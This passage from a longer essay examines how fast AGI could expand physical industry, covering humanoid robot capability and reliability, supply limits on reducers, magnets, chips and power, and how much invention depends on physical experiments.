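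Public competitions provide more independent evidence. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the fastest robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. But Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. This fits the view that simulators teach running better than practical tasks. Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics, thinks the hardest part of everyday tasks is recognising that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next.

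### What robots do for paying customers

The paid work in the table involved robots from two of Physical Intelligence's partners, Weave and Ultra. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that the robots in both settings call on remote staff when they get stuck. If "96.4% autonomous" refers to working time, as the laundromat figure does, people helped for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. At that rate, one person could in principle look after more than 20 robots, although some would have to wait when several got stuck at once. RoboHorizon reports a packing rate of 165 items an hour, or one about every 22 seconds.

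The operators help remotely, and AGI can do remote work by definition. An AGI as good as these operators could therefore replace them without any change to the robots. This is good evidence for Binder's view, at least for packing and folding, although it comes from companies that sell the robots and software.

There is less evidence from factories. McKinsey found that fewer than ten of about 50 humanoid companies had reached scaled pilots or precommercial deployments. In car plants and warehouses, their robots mostly carry parts and containers along mapped routes. Figure has tested its humanoids on a BMW production line, but McKinsey concludes that humanoids have so far succeeded on predictable routes and at repeatable tasks, not at assembly that requires dexterity.

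### Whether AGI would bring the missing control

Binder argues that a system able to do all remote work would already have mastered spatial reasoning, real-time control and learning on the job. A person can operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months, and AGI should learn at least as fast. The largest models react too slowly to control motors, but they could train small, fast models to do so, as developers do now.

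General knowledge alone hasn't been enough to run robots well so far. Physical Intelligence tried Holson's challenges with its own robot model and with an ordinary vision-language model that had no earlier robot training, and gave both the same task recordings to learn from. The vision-language model failed every task and on average got 9 per cent of the way through, against 72 per cent for the robot model. But an ordinary vision-language model is far from AGI and can't learn a new skill as quickly as a person can.

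Better planning might also get more out of the motor skills that robots already have. BusinessGhana reports that in an early experiment with π0.7 and an air fryer, about half an hour spent rewording the instructions raised the robot's success rate from 5 per cent to 95 per cent. This is one researcher's account of one task, but it suggests that poor instructions can keep a robot from using a skill it has already learned.

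Lack of data would be a smaller problem for AGI. Holson says each step towards a more general skill takes about ten times as much data. Three such steps would raise a nine-hour requirement to 9,000 hours, which one robot could record in about a year of continuous work and a thousand robots could record in nine hours. Companies now have to pay people to operate the robots during recording. AGI could operate them itself, but someone would first have to build the thousand robots.

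### The jobs a self-expanding industry needs done

Binder also examines which jobs robots would have to take over. He starts with the mix of industries in his fastest-growing economy and lists the occupations in those industries. He then breaks the jobs into activities using O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorts the activities by what it would take to automate them.

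| Kind of work | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| No longer needed, or possible to do remotely | 53% |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% |
| Inspecting, measuring and reading instruments | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | about 16.5% |
| Manual work outdoors, such as construction | about 10.5% |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | about 6% |

The remote work is mostly record-keeping, paperwork and coordination. AI can operate a crane or lorry fitted with sensors and electronic controls, and self-driving lorries already work in some mines. Fixed sensors or small drones could do most of the inspection. In April 2026, Google DeepMind released a model that robots can use to read gauges.

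The manual third is the difficult part. Within it, factory work is the easiest to automate, because engineers control the lighting, the layout and the flow of parts. Setting up a robot arm now often costs several times as much as the arm itself, because somebody has to plan every motion and how to handle every exception. If AGI did this planning, arms would become worthwhile for many jobs that change too often to justify the setup cost today.

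Outdoor work is less predictable, but much of what people still do by hand on an industrial building site is coarse, such as laying pipes or guiding a steel beam into place. Nobody sells a general-purpose construction robot, which Binder suggests is because nobody could have controlled one. He imagines a boom lift with robot arms in place of the basket. Repair is the hardest, since every breakdown is different and the broken part is often in a cramped space. AGI could diagnose the fault, but a machine would still have to reach the part.

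Binder's method probably understates manual work, because it counts how many people perform an activity, not how long they spend on it. A welder may weld for most of the day and fill in a form at the end, yet both activities appear in the database. The remaining manual jobs are also a biased sample, because factories have already automated the tasks that were cheapest to automate. The sorting depends on judgement too, and Binder says he didn't grade the construction tasks one by one.

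The exact share of labour that is manual matters less than whether any essential job cannot be automated. If manual work made up half of labour instead of a third, factories would need more robots. But if robots couldn't repair machines, the 6 per cent of labour that goes into repair would limit everything else.

### Brooks's argument from touch

In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match human hands within decades. He notes that researchers have worked on robot manipulation for more than 65 years, but most industrial robots still use suction cups or a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but none has made one strong and durable enough for industrial use.

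Brooks's main objection is to how the robots are trained. Tesla and Figure plan to teach their humanoids largely from videos of people working, hoping that robots will learn from large amounts of data as language models did. Brooks replies that earlier successes depended on giving the learning system the right data in the right form. For example, speech recognition systems learned from sound that engineers had filtered and sliced, using methods from the telephone industry that preserve what a human listener needs. Fortune reports that there is no comparable tradition of preparing data on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, and video doesn't record what they sense.

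Physical Intelligence's results, which came three months later, weaken part of this argument. Brooks had named two of Holson's challenges as examples of what robots would need to do. Physical Intelligence's robot completed one, cleaning peanut butter off its own hand. No one had claimed the other, hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, because the company's gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Cameras on the robot's wrists partly made up for its lack of touch. For example, when a knife pressed into bread, the model could estimate the force from how far the bread gave way.

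A 52 per cent success rate on tasks with their own training data is a long way from general dexterity, as Brooks could point out, and his prediction about human-like hands may well prove right. But he is arguing against companies that want one humanoid to do every manual job, whereas a factory owner can use a different machine for each job.

### Working without good hands

People who have lost a hand show how much an intelligent mind can do with a crude gripper. The split-hook prosthesis has two rigid fingers that the wearer opens with a cable, yet wearers farm, weld and work in construction. People with anaesthetised fingertips become clumsy, but they can still lift a full glass without spilling it.

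Binder infers from people who use prosthetic hooks that human-level intelligence matters more than human-like hands. The comparison somewhat favours robots, because many people who wear a hook also have a natural hand, and the pull of the hook's cable gives them some sense of how hard they are gripping. They also learned how objects behave before they lost the hand, or by using the other one.

Teleoperation is more direct evidence, because the operator has to use the robot's actual body. People have remotely driven humanoids through loading a dishwasher, folding laundry and cooking a steak, though slowly. But the recordings that Binder reviewed contain few examples of tool use or forceful work, so they are better evidence about packing goods than about loosening a rusted bolt. Operators also get little or no force feedback. Holson estimated from videos that robots trained through teleoperation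 are precise to only 1 to 3 centimetres, according to IEEE Spectrum. Inserting a key takes much finer control, so any robots that managed it were either more precise than he estimated or corrected their aim as they went.

Factories can also avoid much of the need for dexterity. A robot doesn't have to grip a screwdriver if engineers fix the screwdriver to its arm, and automatic screwdriving stations already detect a crooked screw from its resistance to turning. Designers can add pins that guide two parts into position, or connectors that lock when a machine pushes them together. For repairs, one robot can swap out a whole module and another can fix it on a bench. These changes are easiest in new factories. Many existing ones have connectors behind panels and bolts inside cabinets, where a mechanic works by feel. Binder expects automation to lag longest there, since today's grippers have almost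 no sense of touch.

Wire harnesses are hard to automate even in a new factory. A harness is the bundle of cables that connects the electrical parts of a car or aircraft, and workers still assemble nearly all harnesses by hand. Machines can cut, strip, splice and tape the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness. The cables bend unpredictably, harnesses come in many variants, and labour has been cheap enough that few firms have tried hard to replace it. Laboratory robots are only beginning to route single wires into clamps.

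AGI might solve this by better predicting how a cable will move. If it didn't, engineers could split the harness into short standard pieces or replace some of the cables with circuit boards. Either change would take time to design and test, and the redesigned product might cost more. Harness assembly happens at an open, well-lit bench, so human workers could keep doing it while robots took over the jobs around them.

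### How reliable robots would have to be

A robot that usually succeeds at each step may still be useless for a long job. If a job has 100 steps and the robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes without an error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). At 99.9 per cent per step, this rises to 90 per cent.

Recovering from errors improves these figures enormously. If a robot makes an error on a fraction *e* of steps and puts right a fraction *r* of its errors, it completes *n* steps with probability

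(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

For a job with 100 steps, this gives:

| Success per step | No recovery | 90% of errors put right | 99% of errors put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

A fairly clumsy robot that fixes nearly all its mistakes does better than a much more skilful one that fixes none. AGI should help most with fixing mistakes, because noticing a fault and planning around it are mental tasks. The same DeepMind model that reads gauges is better than its predecessor at judging from camera images whether a step has worked.

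But a robot can't retry every step, because some errors, such as dropping a glass panel, can destroy the part. Other errors stay hidden until much later. A connector can look fully inserted but work loose after a month of vibration. The formula also treats errors as independent, whereas a worn gripper or a bad batch of parts can cause the same failure repeatedly.

On a production line, the time lost to each error matters as much as the number of errors. A line with 100 robots that each perform one operation a minute, with 99.9 per cent success, would have a fault about every ten minutes. If each fault stops the line for five minutes while a technician clears it, the line runs only two-thirds of the time. If an AI system clears each fault in 15 seconds, the line runs about 98 per cent of the time with the same robots. Many factories also keep a small stock of parts between stations, so that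 a brief stop at one station doesn't halt the whole line.

Proving this kind of reliability takes far more trials than a typical demonstration includes. Even if a robot never failed, it would have to complete about 3,000 operations before a buyer could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was below one in a thousand. At the warehouse's packing rate, that would take about 18 hours. Proving a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take one robot more than two years, or a hundred robots about a week.

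Battery life is a simpler limit on humanoids' uptime. Most run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey, while shifts last eight to twelve. Swappable batteries would help, and a fixed arm can run on mains power. An owner could also buy spare robots, which would add little to the cost of a whole factory. A robot that often stopped and left an expensive machine idle would cost more.

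Holson thinks the step from demonstration to product takes longest. Waymo's self-driving cars were on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. His estimate for useful home robots has fallen from at least 15 years to at least six. Factories should be easier than homes, because they can keep people out of the robots' way and hold conditions steady. AGI would shorten the work of finding and fixing rare failures, but a joint that wears out after a year of use would still take a year to fail.

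### How much delay unsolved manual work would cause

Binder guesses that if industry had to automate everything today, a few per cent of tasks would be impossible and a larger share would be awkward. He doesn't expect this to delay growth much, because building enough robots would take several years anyway and AGI could improve the designs meanwhile.

His argument holds up under a less favourable assumption. Suppose robots could do all the factory work but only half the outdoor work and none of the repairs. People would still have to do about 11 per cent of the original labour, so the same number of workers could support nearly nine times as much output. Even if repairing the robots took an hour of human work for every 20 hours they ran, the limit would still be about eightfold.

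At the pace of Binder's transition model, the economy would expand eightfold in eight or nine years. Engineers and AGI would have that long to build competent repair robots before a shortage of human workers slowed growth. Firms would also have to train repair workers as fast as output grew. AI coaching could help a former machine operator learn to replace a standard module within weeks. But rebuilding a turbine or servicing a chip-making machine now takes years of experience, so workers with those skills could run short much sooner.

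## How fast factories, parts, chips and power could be built

If robots could do most manual work, buyers would want far more of them than companies make today. A software update could reach every existing robot within days, but companies would have to build the rest out of motors, gears and magnets, mostly in factories that don't exist yet.

### How many robots the world makes

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many robots companies made in 2025 and how quickly output had grown since 2022:

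| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots (quadrupeds) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid output has kept close to this pace. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that the firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 for the whole year, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). That would be almost four times the 2025 figure.

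The counts are uncertain. The head of a Chinese industry body claims that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). That is about twice what either research firm found, possibly because the industry body defines humanoids more loosely.

The humanoid trend is a poor guide to what would happen after AGI. A few new assembly lines are enough to quadruple output when it starts at only 16,000. Most buyers also don't want the robots for ordinary work. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and data collection took more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and reception desks. This demand could run out long before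 it reached a million robots a year, or much larger demand could replace it if robots' skills suddenly improved.

Forecasters who don't appear to assume such an improvement expect growth to slow. IDC (2026), another research firm, forecasts shipments of about 510,000 humanoids by 2030, and Smart Analytics Global gives a similar figure. Shipments would have to double about every 16 months to reach that level from 60,000 in 2026.

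Quadrupeds are a better guide because companies buy them for inspection and security work. Chinese manufacturers sell basic models for about $1,600, less than a tenth of what Boston Dynamics charges for its own. Industrial arms show how a mature market grows. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the industry's trade federation, IFR, reports more than 600,000 installations in 2025 and forecasts 806,000 in 2029.

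### New factories and converted car plants

Car factories are probably the best guide to how long a factory for humanoid robots would take to build, because the assembly work is similar. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after construction began. Epoch AI's best case for China is six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual there, and its figure for most Western countries is two years or more. Putting up the building is easier than the work that follows, when engineers have to install precise equipment, test it and develop a process that works.

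Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford switched a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and Epoch AI expects a full conversion in the United States to take six to ten months.

Tesla is now trying this with its Optimus humanoid. It cleared two car assembly lines from its plant in Fremont, California, in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). By October 2026 it had made its first production-quality robots there. Tesla designed the new line for a million robots a year, and Elon Musk wants to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). But he has said that this will take at least a year and perhaps longer, and Tesla hasn't published how many robots it has made, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*.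 In July Musk told analysts that Optimus would be harder to scale than any product Tesla had made, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

At Fremont, the slow part is raising output after production has started. Estimates of the time needed to build or convert a plant don't include this.

The number of factories needed seems manageable. Agility Robotics has a 70,000-square-foot plant that it says will make 10,000 humanoids a year. Epoch AI assumes the plant will make 60 per cent of that, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that car plants produce. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which Epoch AI compares to 20 of Tesla's largest factories. It estimates that 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

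The estimate of 120,000 workers looks too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people, or one for every 12 humanoids a year at Epoch AI's assumed output. At that ratio, making ten million humanoids a year would take more than 800,000 workers. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but 120,000 workers would each have to make more than 80 humanoids a year. Even 800,000 workers would be less than 1 per cent of China's manufacturing workforce, and companies could train most of them while building the factories.

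### Gears, sensors and hands

A factory also needs parts, and the scarcest ones are reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Reducing the speed a hundredfold increases the turning force almost a hundredfold. The gears have to be accurate to within micrometres. A typical humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, of three main types.

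To find out how many humanoids the present supply of a part could support, Epoch AI divides the number made each year by the number in each robot:

| Type of reducer | Typical use | Made per year | Per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

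Reducers are the scarcest part, and today's supply would allow only 500,000 humanoids a year even if manufacturers of industrial arms and other machines got none. Humanoid output, about 64,000 a year at the pace of late 2026, would reach that limit after just three more doublings. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors at about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful.

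These limits depend on a parts list that could easily change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because robots have no standard parts list and supply data are poor. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* also ranks the risks differently, placing strain wave reducers above cycloidal ones because they have tighter tolerances and only a few companies make them. It adds force sensors, which skilled staff have to calibrate one by one, and roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push.

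Dexterous hands would need many more small actuators. McKinsey reports that Tesla's latest Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands. Epoch AI says there are 50 in each hand, but it may have misread the total for both hands. If each of the 50 hand actuators needed its own strain wave reducer, a robot would use 62 instead of 12, and today's supply would be enough for fewer than 200,000 humanoids a year. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing factories may not be able to make them. But Physical Intelligence's results suggest that robots with simple grippers could do a lot of warehouse work and light manufacturing.

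Reducer makers could expand much faster than chipmakers, because they don't need clean rooms and their tolerances are about a thousand times looser. Epoch AI expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. If demand surged, it thinks a 10- to 30-fold increase by 2030 would be plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. A lack of orders now holds suppliers back. They won't build large plants until they can count on years of sales, and humanoids will stay expensive until those plants are built. If AGI made robots useful, suppliers would have enough demand to build them.

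Tesla's plans will test how quickly parts makers can expand. A million robots a year, built from Epoch AI's parts list, would use six million planetary reducers, twice as many as the world now makes annually. Tesla designs its own motors and gearboxes, so it may use different types, but it or its suppliers would still need a lot of new capacity to make precision gears.

### Magnets and export controls

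The most compact motors use permanent magnets made from rare-earth metals, mainly neodymium. McKinsey estimates that China does about 69 per cent of rare-earth mining and 90 per cent of magnet processing and refining. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for magnets containing certain heavier rare earths, and Musk has said a magnet shortage affected Optimus production.

The licences affect where robots get built more than how many get built. Chinese companies already ship about 97 per cent of the world's humanoids, and the controls don't cut them off from Chinese magnets. An American company that wanted to make millions of robots would have to get licences, help build a magnet industry outside China, or redesign its motors to use weaker magnets and accept more weight.

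The quantity of magnets needed would matter if humanoid output were very high. If each humanoid contained 3 kg of magnets, building ten million a year would take 30,000 tonnes, roughly a tenth of current world magnet production. Building a billion a year would take about ten times current production.

### Ten million robots a year or a billion

Epoch AI combines these limits in a scenario where demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, because they have become able to do most manual work. It then estimates annual output by the end of 2030:

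| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million, if things go unusually well |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million, plausible but near the limit of reducer supply |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion, which looks hard in three years |

The humanoid figures are slightly below the 10 to 30 million that Epoch AI gets by extrapolating from wartime production surges. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, which would leave only about two years of full-speed growth. Drone production could grow sooner because small workshops can assemble drones.

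Humanoids and quadrupeds can't both reach the top of their ranges in the middle column, because together they would need too many planetary reducers. Epoch AI's parts list implies four in each quadruped. Ten million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds would then need 120 million reducers, or 40 times present output, which is more than the 10- to 30-fold increase Epoch AI considers plausible. The lower ends of the ranges, 5 million humanoids and 8 million quadrupeds, would need about 21 times present output.

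Todd thinks output could reach about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps in less than five years. He bases this on the weight of the cars the world makes each year, which is about 135 billion kg (90 million cars at 1,500 kg each). If converted car plants could produce half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year.

An estimate based on factory space is much lower. The world's car plants cover about 900 million square feet, assuming they make 0.1 cars per square foot each year. If they made humanoids at the density Epoch AI expects from Agility's plant, they would produce about 80 million a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Todd in effect assumes that a plant can make nine or ten humanoids in the time and space it now needs for one car, because humanoids weigh so much less. But assembly time depends more on the number of parts and joints than on weight. Agility's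 plant is new and small, so later ones may do better, though probably not ten times better without a very different design.

The supply of parts would also have to grow much faster than Epoch AI thinks plausible. A billion humanoids would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. To reach that level in five years, reducer makers would have to double their output every five and a half months. A commenter on Todd's post argues that parts suppliers limit production far more often than the final factory does. The commenter says the closest comparison to a humanoid is a surgical robot or a chip-making machine, which people still build largely by hand, and expects scaling up to take 20 years.

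Part of the gap comes from the different time spans. Suppose humanoid output reached 5 to 10 million a year after three years and then doubled every five to eight months, the rate Epoch AI gives for four-legged robots after a surge in demand. By the end of year five, output would be between 40 and 280 million a year, which is much closer to a billion but still well short of it.

The remaining gap depends mostly on how much AI would help. Epoch AI deliberately assumes that managers and engineers are human and that robots don't build robots. In Todd's slow case, manufacturers can't use car plants, and the build-out takes 17 years of yearly doubling. He guesses that a superintelligence could speed up a build-out by a factor of two to ten, which would shorten the 17 years to between 1.7 and 8.5 years. He doesn't derive this factor, and he asks readers who know about manufacturing to correct him.

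Robots would quickly solve the labour shortage. Ten million humanoids working around the clock would work as many hours as about 40 million people, which is 50 times the staff their own factories would need even on the high estimate. But they would still need grinding machines to make gears. Several million humanoids a year therefore seems likely within three years of a breakthrough if governments allow it, and tens of millions within five years seems reasonable. A billion would require AI to expand supply chains much better than people do now.

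### Why chips are the hardest case

Chip factories, known as fabs, are probably the slowest part of the supply chain to expand. A semiconductor engineer who develops AI for a fab expects only a modest speed-up even if AGI arrived tomorrow with capable humanoids and could do all computer-based work at ten times human speed. Growth in chip output would rise from 7 per cent a year to between 8.4 and 9.1 per cent over the next two to three years. For the most advanced chips, growth would rise from 14 per cent to about 17 or 18 per cent. At that rate, their output would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

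The first reason is the supply of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tonnes. The engineer puts ASML's capacity at about 65 a year. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for one, including seven to nine months for assembly and setup in the fab. Chipmakers have installed roughly 300 so far, so to double that number in a year, ASML would have to deliver nearly five times as many as it can now. Its suppliers of extremely precise mirrors and lasers would have to expand first.

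New fabs also take one to two years to reach a good yield (the share of chips that work). A silicon wafer goes through thousands of steps over several months, and a small change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. Engineers have to run real wafers, find out what went wrong, adjust the process and try again. AGI could analyse the failures almost instantly, but it would still have to wait for the next batch. Some defects appear only when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day.

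An advanced fab also takes two to four years to build and costs $10 billion to $25 billion. Once a fab is running, humanoids wouldn't speed up production much, because machines already do nearly everything except maintenance and repairs. The engineer expects perfectly reliable humanoid technicians to add less than 1 per cent to output.

These are good reasons to expect little change in the first two or three years, when most new chips will come from fabs that companies have already started building. They are much weaker reasons to expect slow growth five or ten years later. The engineer's estimate of a 20 to 30 per cent improvement in growth isn't calculated from the delays, and the engineer calls it a guess. The engineer would change their mind if ASML went from making 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

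Binder doubts that chips would hold back the wider economy. They make up a small share of the equipment that a growing economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them, and it could make up for long waits by ordering early. If output has to double every year and a machine takes 18 months to make, its maker must start 2.8 times as many machines as it currently delivers. If a fab takes three years to build, builders must start eight times as many as they currently finish. One commenter replied that more spending may not be enough to expand such a complex industry so quickly, and that chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder granted that he hadn't studied the question in detail.

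Robots may not need many advanced chips. Most humanoid makers use ready-made computing boards, and McKinsey thinks the difficulty is making the electronics work together safely, not a shortage of components. Older chips, which are made without extreme ultraviolet light, are also easier to produce in larger numbers.

If each robot needed as much computing as a human brain, chips would become a serious limit somewhere between ten million and a billion robots. On Binder's central figures, one $425,000 server with eight AI chips could run about 30 robots around the clock, which works out to about $14,000 of computing per robot. Ten million robots would need 2.7 million AI chips. A billion would need 270 million, at a cost of about $14 trillion, or half the yearly output of the United States. But Todd notes that AI software becomes about three times as efficient each year. If that continued for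 five years, a billion robots would need only about a million of today's chips. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to limit the number of AI systems doing research and management than the number of robots.

### Power stations and transformers

Electricity wouldn't limit the first ten million robots either. Todd puts Optimus's consumption at about 0.3 kilowatts, and by Binder's figures, brain-level computing would add 0.4 kilowatts. Ten million robots running constantly would draw 7 gigawatts, about as much as seven large nuclear reactors produce. A billion would draw 700 gigawatts, about a fifth of the electricity the world now generates. Smelters, chip fabs and the other industries that supply robot factories would need additional power.

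China is much better placed than the United States to supply the electricity. In 2024 China added about 360 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, while American developers added about 49 gigawatts of large-scale capacity of all kinds. Both countries added more in 2025. These capacity figures overstate how much electricity is produced, because solar panels in China average about a seventh of their rated output over the year. China's electricity use grew by about 7 per cent in 2024, and American use by 2 to 3 per cent.

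In Binder's model of the transition, the first doubling of energy output takes a little over four years, which means growth of about 17 per cent a year. To match that, energy output would have to grow about two and a half times as fast as it did in 2024 in China, and about seven times as fast in the United States. China came close to 17 per cent in the mid-2000s, although from a much smaller base.

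Power equipment is already scarce in the United States. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years, and buyers of large gas turbines often had to wait longer. Building a transformer takes months, so most of the wait for one is time in a queue. Manufacturers have been slow to add capacity because they remember earlier booms that ended with idle factories. Firm orders for a decade of rapid growth would remove that worry, but new transformer factories would still need special steel for the magnetic cores and workers who can wind large copper coils, which is still done largely by hand.

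Companies can avoid some of the wait by building solar panels and batteries next to a factory, which takes about a year, or by running the factory on small gas engines, whose electricity costs more per kilowatt-hour. In October 2026, Tesla reported a record backlog of orders for its large grid batteries, which it attributed partly to power shortages. A robot factory could easily pay these higher prices, because electricity is a small part of the cost of making a robot. An aluminium smelter couldn't, so a power shortage would affect metal production first.

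## How much invention depends on physical experiments and tests

New factories are useful only if they have designs that work. Binder's plastic solar film, batteries and durable robot hands exist at best as laboratory samples, and someone has to find out whether they last. New technology might follow AGI within months if a superintelligence could work this out by thinking, but if it had to build and test things as often as engineers do now, testing would delay even its best designs.

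### When more intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, explains in *Machines of Loving Grace* that intelligence can have diminishing returns, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He asks what a project would run short of if it had all the intelligence it could use.

He names five limits. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few measurements to choose between theories. Some systems are chaotic, so tiny errors soon ruin any forecast. Laws and habits delay many things that work technically. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics.

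Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, that happen about once a year. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests talent is scarcer than laboratory time. His main example is CRISPR. Scientists had known about this bacterial defence system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

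CRISPR gene editing is a weaker example than it looks, because better thinkers might have run the necessary experiments sooner but couldn't have skipped them all. Researchers noticed the repeating DNA in 1987, but nobody showed experimentally that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. The editing tool followed five years later, after more experiments on how the system works.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because some experiments have to be done one after another. A reader on the forum LessWrong, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, saw no reason to be confident that AI couldn't speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Amodei partly agrees, and expects AI to get round many of the limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

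### What a partial speed-up is worth

Suppose a new machine takes ten years to develop. Engineers spend six of them thinking (designing, calculating, analysing results) and four waiting for tests. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, six years shrink to about three weeks, but the project still takes just over four years. In general, it takes

*T* = 10 × (0.6/*s* + 0.4/*m*)

years, where *s* is how many times faster the thinking gets and *m* is how many times faster the testing gets. Raising *s* from 100 to infinity saves only another three weeks.

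Any further gain has to come from testing. Suppose the four years consist of 16 consecutive three-month tests. Each row in the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change, besides faster thinking | Time spent testing | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 4 years and 3 weeks |
| Half the tests prove unnecessary | 2 years | 2 years and 3 weeks |
| The other eight run two at a time | 1 year | 1 year and 3 weeks |
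| Each test takes one month instead of three | 4 months | Under 5 months |

With all these changes, the project goes about 25 times faster instead of 2.5 times. But tests can run side by side only if they don't depend on each other's results. A laboratory can put 16 alloys into 16 furnaces on the same day, but an engineer may need to know why the first engine cracked before designing the second.

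Engineers can sometimes shorten a test by making conditions harsher. Makers of medical packaging often assume that plastics age twice as fast for every 10°C of extra heat. On that assumption, seven and a half months at 65°C is equivalent to ten years on a shelf at 25°C. This works only if heat speeds up the process that would cause the failure. Extra heat can melt a glue that would have lasted for decades, and a heat test doesn't measure damage from vibration.

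### Could a superintelligence do without most experiments?

Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that the video wouldn't contain the necessary information. A gentle breeze pushes two apples billions of times harder than the gravity between them does. On a webcam they fall side by side, which looks like evidence that objects don't attract each other. To measure the attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts.

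titotal is right about the apple, but the example is a poor guide to AGI, which could read about relativity in a textbook. No textbook contains the wear rate of a bearing that nobody has built, or the impurities that a particular furnace will leave in its steel.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes a more moderate position. It accepts that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for results. But it argues that they could look for answers in old data, or replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98 per cent of the time, provided the tests are independent. If all 25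 test a drug on mice, and the drug affects people differently, they will all be wrong in the same way.

Engineers can also choose a design that works whichever theory is true. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of navigation satellites, whose builders designed the clocks to run with or without Einstein's correction. On an early satellite in 1977, engineers left the correction off for about 20 days, measured the clock's drift and then switched it on. The design let them launch before they were certain the correction was needed, but they still tested it in orbit.

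The website also cites Einstein as someone who deduced a great deal from little data. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before astronomers confirmed the theory during the solar eclipse of 1919. But collecting that data on Mercury took many decades of careful telescope measurements. Einstein's reasoning also went wrong in 1911, when he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by half the correct amount. He corrected the error by the end of 1915, before anyone had measured the bending.

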